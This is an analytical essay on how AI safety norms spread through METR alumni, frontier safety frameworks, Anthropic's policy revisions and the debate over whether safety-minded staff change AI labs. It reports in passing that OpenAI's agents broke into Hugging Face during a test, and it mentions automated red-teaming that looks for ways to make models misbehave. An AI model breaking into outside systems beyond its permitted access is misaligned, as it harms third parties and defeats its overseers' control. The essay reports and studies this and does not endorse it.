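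Others went into government. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus, leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that studies how well people can understand and monitor AI models. Another MATS alumnus, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, helped METR test GPT-4 before its release and then co-founded PRISM Eval, where he built a system that automatically looks for ways to make models misbehave. He evidently took his testing skills with him, but it is unknown whether he also took METR's standards for when a model is too dangerous to release.

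### Where frontier safety frameworks came from

METR's best-known idea, the frontier safety framework, can be traced in more detail because companies had to put it in writing. Such a framework commits a developer in advance to certain safeguards if its models reach certain levels of ability. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Its developer should have security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model, and should have reliable barriers to misuse in place before anyone uses it. If the developer cannot secure the model, it should stop building others with such abilities until it can.

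The proposal has five parts. A developer specifies which abilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, what those safeguards are, and how it will test for the abilities in time. It also says whether it is prepared to pause if the safeguards fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it keeps these commitments.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. ARC Evals published its proposal for such policies a week later, but it had already been advising several parties on them. METR credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing. elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a reference page on LessWrong, describes the idea as ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's policy as an implementation of it.

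Anthropic seems to have adopted the framework through outside advice. None of these three people brought it to Anthropic by taking a job there. Karnofsky joined full-time in January 2025, sixteen months after Anthropic had adopted the policy. Christiano and Amodei had been colleagues at OpenAI, but they are unlikely to have learned this norm there, since OpenAI had no such framework until December 2023.

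It is well documented that ARC Evals designed the framework and that Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Anthropic's reasons for agreeing are a matter of inference. Its founders may have trusted the proposal more because they knew Christiano. But they had left OpenAI over safety, so they might have welcomed a similar policy even from strangers.

The idea could also spread through the text, since any company could have copied ARC's definition without hiring anyone. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 essay by Hubinger, repeats the definition word for word.

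### How other companies came to adopt them

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy encouraged both companies and they followed "within a few months", though DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy. The order and similarity of the policies fit this explanation, as does the direction of hiring. Engineers have mostly been moving toward Anthropic, so former Anthropic staff are unlikely to have taken the idea to the other two companies.

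However, Anthropic's example was only one outside influence. ARC Evals was advising several parties, which may have included OpenAI and DeepMind, and the British government was calling for "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes this call and says that Anthropic would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI and DeepMind could have been responding to any of the three, and the policies don't show which mattered most.

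Government influence is clearer for the companies that adopted safety policies later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By March 2025, METR (2025) could list nine more, from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

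There is no obvious sign that former METR or Anthropic employees wrote the policies at Naver, G42 or Nvidia, though nobody seems to have checked systematically. Microsoft and Amazon had close business ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could have spread the idea without anyone changing jobs. A public promise and a recognizable template to copy are probably enough to explain most of the nine.

But some companies that promised a safety policy did not produce one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI on its devices. Mistral's founders could not have taken a framework with them from DeepMind and Meta, their former employers, because they started Mistral in 2023, before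 either company had one.

The later companies also copied some parts more often than others. METR compares nine elements across the twelve policies. All nine later policies included safeguards for releasing models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates, but only six set thresholds for dangerous abilities, five gave conditions for halting development, and four committed the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities.

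METR drew its list of nine elements from the first three policies, so it means little that those three contain all of them. Meta, G42 and Microsoft also have all nine, which is more informative. If only people from METR or Anthropic could pass on a whole framework, few companies without them should have every element. But a commitment to stop building a model, the element most likely to cost a company money, was among those that spread least.

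Policies with the same headings can also differ greatly in substance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies of twelve companies and found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best current practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. If sharing a norm means agreeing about when to stop, most of these companies have not clearly shown that they share one.

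Governments have since required some companies to publish their frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one, and New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also address them. In 2023, METR hoped that voluntary policies would give regulators practices to start from and experienced people to hire. The practices have clearly reached the law. But when a company publishes a framework because the law requires it, the framework is not evidence of what its staff believe, so new frameworks will be less useful for studying how norms spread.

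### The third version of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has since changed its commitment to pause development or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind, which in 2023 it called perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. The commitment was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

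Some of the earlier revisions were small. In the first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Version 2.2 mattered more, though Anthropic classes it as a minor revision. It took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards, and it made the security standard for that level easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders from what the standard covered.

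Version 3, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards for very capable models are now mostly recommendations to the industry. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

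Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, which makes it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act.
- **Politics.** Governments have come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and federal action in the United States has been slow.
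- **Cost.** One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report judged that protecting a model from the most capable states is not currently possible, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argues that the old policy worked in some respects. To meet its requirements, the company developed better filters to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. This is fairly good evidence that a written norm can change what a lab does, though Anthropic is judging its own policy.

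Karnofsky, who had helped to frame the original idea, led the work on version 3. He is the clearest case of someone taking the idea from its authors into a lab, yet he used his position there to loosen it. He thinks the old policy put pressure on staff to find that models had not crossed a threshold, because the opposite finding could have forced the company to pause while others carried on, which he thinks would probably have done little good.

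Karnofsky's doubts about a developer pausing alone are at least partly older than his job at Anthropic. METR's proposal, which he helped with before he worked there, already allowed a developer to continue despite the danger if its competitors' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. However, Karnofsky also says that he has become more skeptical of binding commitments.

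Critics had attacked such policies from the start. One widely read response in 2023 was titled "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", and some people doubted that Anthropic's commitments would stop it from doing something it wanted to do. Version 3 partly supports their doubts, since Anthropic removed the commitment before it had to pause. But the critics seem to have been wrong that the requirements were too weak to matter. Karnofsky wanted to change them largely because meeting them could have required a pause of several years.

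Another objection is that Anthropic could meet its new obligations with uninformative reports and easy goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the roadmap and risk reports but points out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. In April 2026, Anthropic responded to some criticism by stating more clearly that it remained free to pause and by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve outside reviewers. A further revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

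GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If they did so soon afterwards, without hiring anyone from Anthropic, that would be better evidence of copying than when they first adopted the policies, because governments had asked them to do that. Competition could also push companies to weaken their policies independently, so the wording of the revisions and the reasons given for them would matter as much as the timing.

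## Whether safety-minded staff change AI labs or are changed by them

Many people who worry about AI take jobs at labs partly to make them safer, so it matters how often the labs change them instead. Opponents of working at labs could see Holden Karnofsky's rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a lab changing a recruit's mind, although he had some of his doubts before he joined.

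Joe Rogero, who tells engineers not to work at any leading lab, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns against training ever larger models, think the lab nearly always wins. Between them they rely on four premises:

1. A lab's pay, prestige, colleagues and daily work shift newcomers' beliefs in the lab's favor.
2. A newcomer has almost no influence on what the lab does.
3. People who work at a lab, or hope to, become less willing to criticize labs in public, and so do their friends.
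4. Safety-minded people could do more good elsewhere.

### The argument over joining

The claim about beliefs concerns socialization, which happens to newcomers in most jobs. Elmore reached it while working on the welfare of wild animals, when she considered placing sympathetic people in US government agencies. After some interviews and a look at historical cases, she decided that the agencies would probably change these people before they achieved anything. She predicts that at most one in ten safety-minded researchers would keep their purpose at an AI lab. One reply is that many people who took finance jobs to give away their salaries seem to have kept their values. Neither side has data, and finance is an easier test because banks have little reason to care what their staff think about charity.

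In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career advice organization 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues may change people's minds for reasons those people would not endorse, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. But it thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat worried about the risks themselves. It adds that colleagues may have good arguments. A recruit who becomes less worried after seeing a safeguard work has learned something, though friends outside the lab may mistake this for giving in.

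Rogero argues that anyone who wants to steer a lab must reach a powerful position without changing sides, push against the company's financial interests and survive the backlash. Elmore thinks joining made some sense around 2016, when a few recruits could help set a small lab's standards, but not at a company with a thousand staff and strong competitors. Elmore's view fits the evidence that founders and early employees have the best chance of setting norms.

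Defenders of working at labs reply that employees can be useful without steering the company, by persuading colleagues, affecting how the lab releases a model or warning a government about what they have seen. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that labs give researchers plenty of money and access to unreleased models, and that any results they publish may make other labs safer too. Rogero answers that labs also use safety research to improve their products. For example, training models on human feedback made them better at following instructions, which made chatbots easier to sell. He also doubts that many employees will be able to sound an alarm, since labs can restrict the most important information to senior staff and a known whistleblower rarely gets a second chance. 80,000 Hours advises readers to treat influence over a lab's culture as a bonus, not a main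 reason to join.

The premise that working at a lab silences critics had good support, because until May 2024 OpenAI used departing employees' equity to pressure them into promising not to criticize it. But a job at a lab can also give critics a much larger audience.

80,000 Hours agrees that there are now many more safety jobs outside the labs. It rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the lab job anyway, because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and if the work is harmful, a better worker does more harm. Elmore expects that almost nothing would change at the labs if all the safety-minded staff resigned, but that the movement outside would speak more clearly.

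### Why influence does not have to balance

In the debate over Elmore's advice, one commenter suspected that nearly everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. The commenter argued that they can't all be right, because net influence across a group seemingly has to be zero. Net influence is zero, since each time one person changes another's mind, it counts once as influence exerted and once as influence received. But most people in a group could still exert slightly more influence than they receive if a few people are very easily led.

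A company's average opinion can also change when the total shifts in each direction are equal. Suppose 1,000 staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and 50 recruits put it at 25%. If they talk until they agree, and everyone's opinion counts equally, they will settle at about 6%, a point above the company's average before the recruits joined. Each recruit comes down by about 19 points and each existing employee goes up by about one, so the total shifts cancel out. This is roughly what Elmore expects.

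But suppose everyone gives the recruits as a group as much weight as the existing staff, because the recruits have studied the subject. They will then all settle at 15%. Recruits come down by 10 points and existing staff go up by 10, but there are twenty times as many existing staff, so the average opinion in the company rises by about 9 points. Both groups may also end up more worried if the recruits bring good arguments and the staff have seen alarming test results.

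A recruit may also affect a lab's decisions without changing anyone's opinion, for example by writing a test that delays a launch. Another may persuade the whole office but have no effect on the chief executive.

### Employee pressure in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that may soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of that work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports more than 1,300 signatures by September.

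The signatures show that concern is common inside the labs, but not that junior staff changed their employers' minds. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. With leaders like these on the list, signing was probably not very risky. The signatories also ask for government action, and the statement does not commit any lab to slow down.

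*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes more direct pressure. After some researchers spoke out against a political group that supports the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to give it a further $25 million. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California.

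OpenAI replied that it has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources also say executives were adapting to a political backlash and safety incidents. Because staff, politicians and events were all pushing OpenAI the same way, we cannot tell from its new positions how much the staff contributed.

Cases where staff and the government wanted different things are more informative. According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, though some of the company's leaders may have shared their objections. OpenAI did sign one, and Caitlin Kalinowski, one of the leaders of its robotics work, then resigned over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons (PC Gamer, *OpenAI hardware leader resigns over concerns about 'surveillance of Americans'*).

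Even if the researchers deserve most of the credit, their success only partly answers Rogero. They had leverage because very few people can do their jobs. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety to keep such people. A newly hired safety researcher has much less leverage. Dissent also has limits. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes them as safety researchers.

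### David Robinson's resignation

Two days later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

He argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, and that this guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. One of his examples is from July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) explains that he wants labs to copy the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one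 person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote.

The comparison has a weakness, since engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a new AI model can. Some trial and error may be the only way to find out, but that doesn't justify running the trials without several layers of protection. If Robinson is right that labs lack this knowledge, they could hire people from nuclear plants and would then rely on them to bring their old employer's norms.

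OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. That week it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests, so its checks can evidently stop one.

Robinson's experience supports Rogero's view of how little one employee can do, since Robinson reported on 12 launches and could not get OpenAI to take the care he wanted. It gives less support to the claim that labs win people over, because he objected to OpenAI's pace after three and a half years there. Nobody outside knows whether he already objected when he joined.

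Robinson also wrote that he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so most of its staff had arrived since early 2023. If a habit of rushing from launch to launch survived the arrival of so many new people, OpenAI socialized them into it, it hired people who already liked to work that way, or competition forced the pace regardless of what they thought.

### Why leavers and stayers both mislead

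Most of the 2026 evidence comes from statements by people leaving the labs or still working there. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training models, resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thinks Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes but feel they must win the race because no competitor would be as responsible.

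Coxon is unusual in having worked at both companies, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's stock, though he still has equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was worried about what competition would make it do later.

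Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building AI (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

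These statements count against the idea that working at a lab makes people forget the danger. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, employees may grow more worried as they learn more, but perhaps the most worried people joined early and got promoted. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, is a rare example of someone whose change of mind can be dated. In September he wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). His concern grew while he worked at a lab, which is the opposite of what Elmore would predict.

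However, what people say on leaving or staying gives a distorted picture of everyone who joined. Suppose 100 worried people join a lab. Forty stop worrying and stay. The other sixty remain worried, and twenty of those resign. Sixty percent of the original group is still worried, but a survey would find 50% among current staff and 100% among those who resigned.

Money and the wish to justify a decision also distort what staff say about the labs. People who resign on principle have reason to describe the lab as beyond repair, while those who stay have reason to think the job is worth doing. Many of those who leave say nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticize it, which put at risk about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's wealth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. People with smaller savings or weaker objections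 presumably signed. Not everyone who leaves is a critic. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, but he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

Anonymous accounts avoid some of these problems. Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews in which the writer Jasmine Sun found that researchers at the leading labs admit the risks and keep building anyway. But the interviews took place after the researchers had joined, so they cannot show whether the job changed their views.

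Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing lab staff's views before and after they joined. AIWI's anonymous survey for employees of six leading companies covers their concerns and what stops them from speaking up. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but that survey also recorded opinions at only one point in time.

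Surveying the same people repeatedly is a simple way to test whether working at a lab changes their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard and compared each person's answers to the same questions. A lab, or preferably an outsider, could survey recruits this way when they accept a job, two years later and after they leave. The survey should also include people who turned down an offer, because views may change over those two years even outside the lab.

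### What recruits may pass on

Such a survey would have to ask about both the size of the risk and what counts as an acceptable response to it. Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether to keep working at a company that builds it. A lab could therefore change recruits' norms about how to respond to the danger without changing their estimates of it.

People changed in this way could spread a lab's norms without meaning to. A former employee who writes safety rules for a government might be worried about AI and still assume that the normal way to handle a dangerous product is to release it and then fix the problems. Someone who has come to believe that a responsible company must stay ahead of its rivals has a reason to found another lab, which would add to the competition. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may be wary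 of hiring people from labs, especially those who still own shares.

But the people who move on are not typical of those who joined. In the example of the 100 recruits, everyone who resigned had kept their original views, so even if the lab had changed many of its staff, it would have sent out only people it hadn't changed. If many of the others later left too, to start companies or for better pay, they would take the lab's norms with them, and investors might well give them more money and authority than they gave the dissenters. So anyone tracing a lab's influence on later organizations would need to know why each person left, as well as how long they had stayed.
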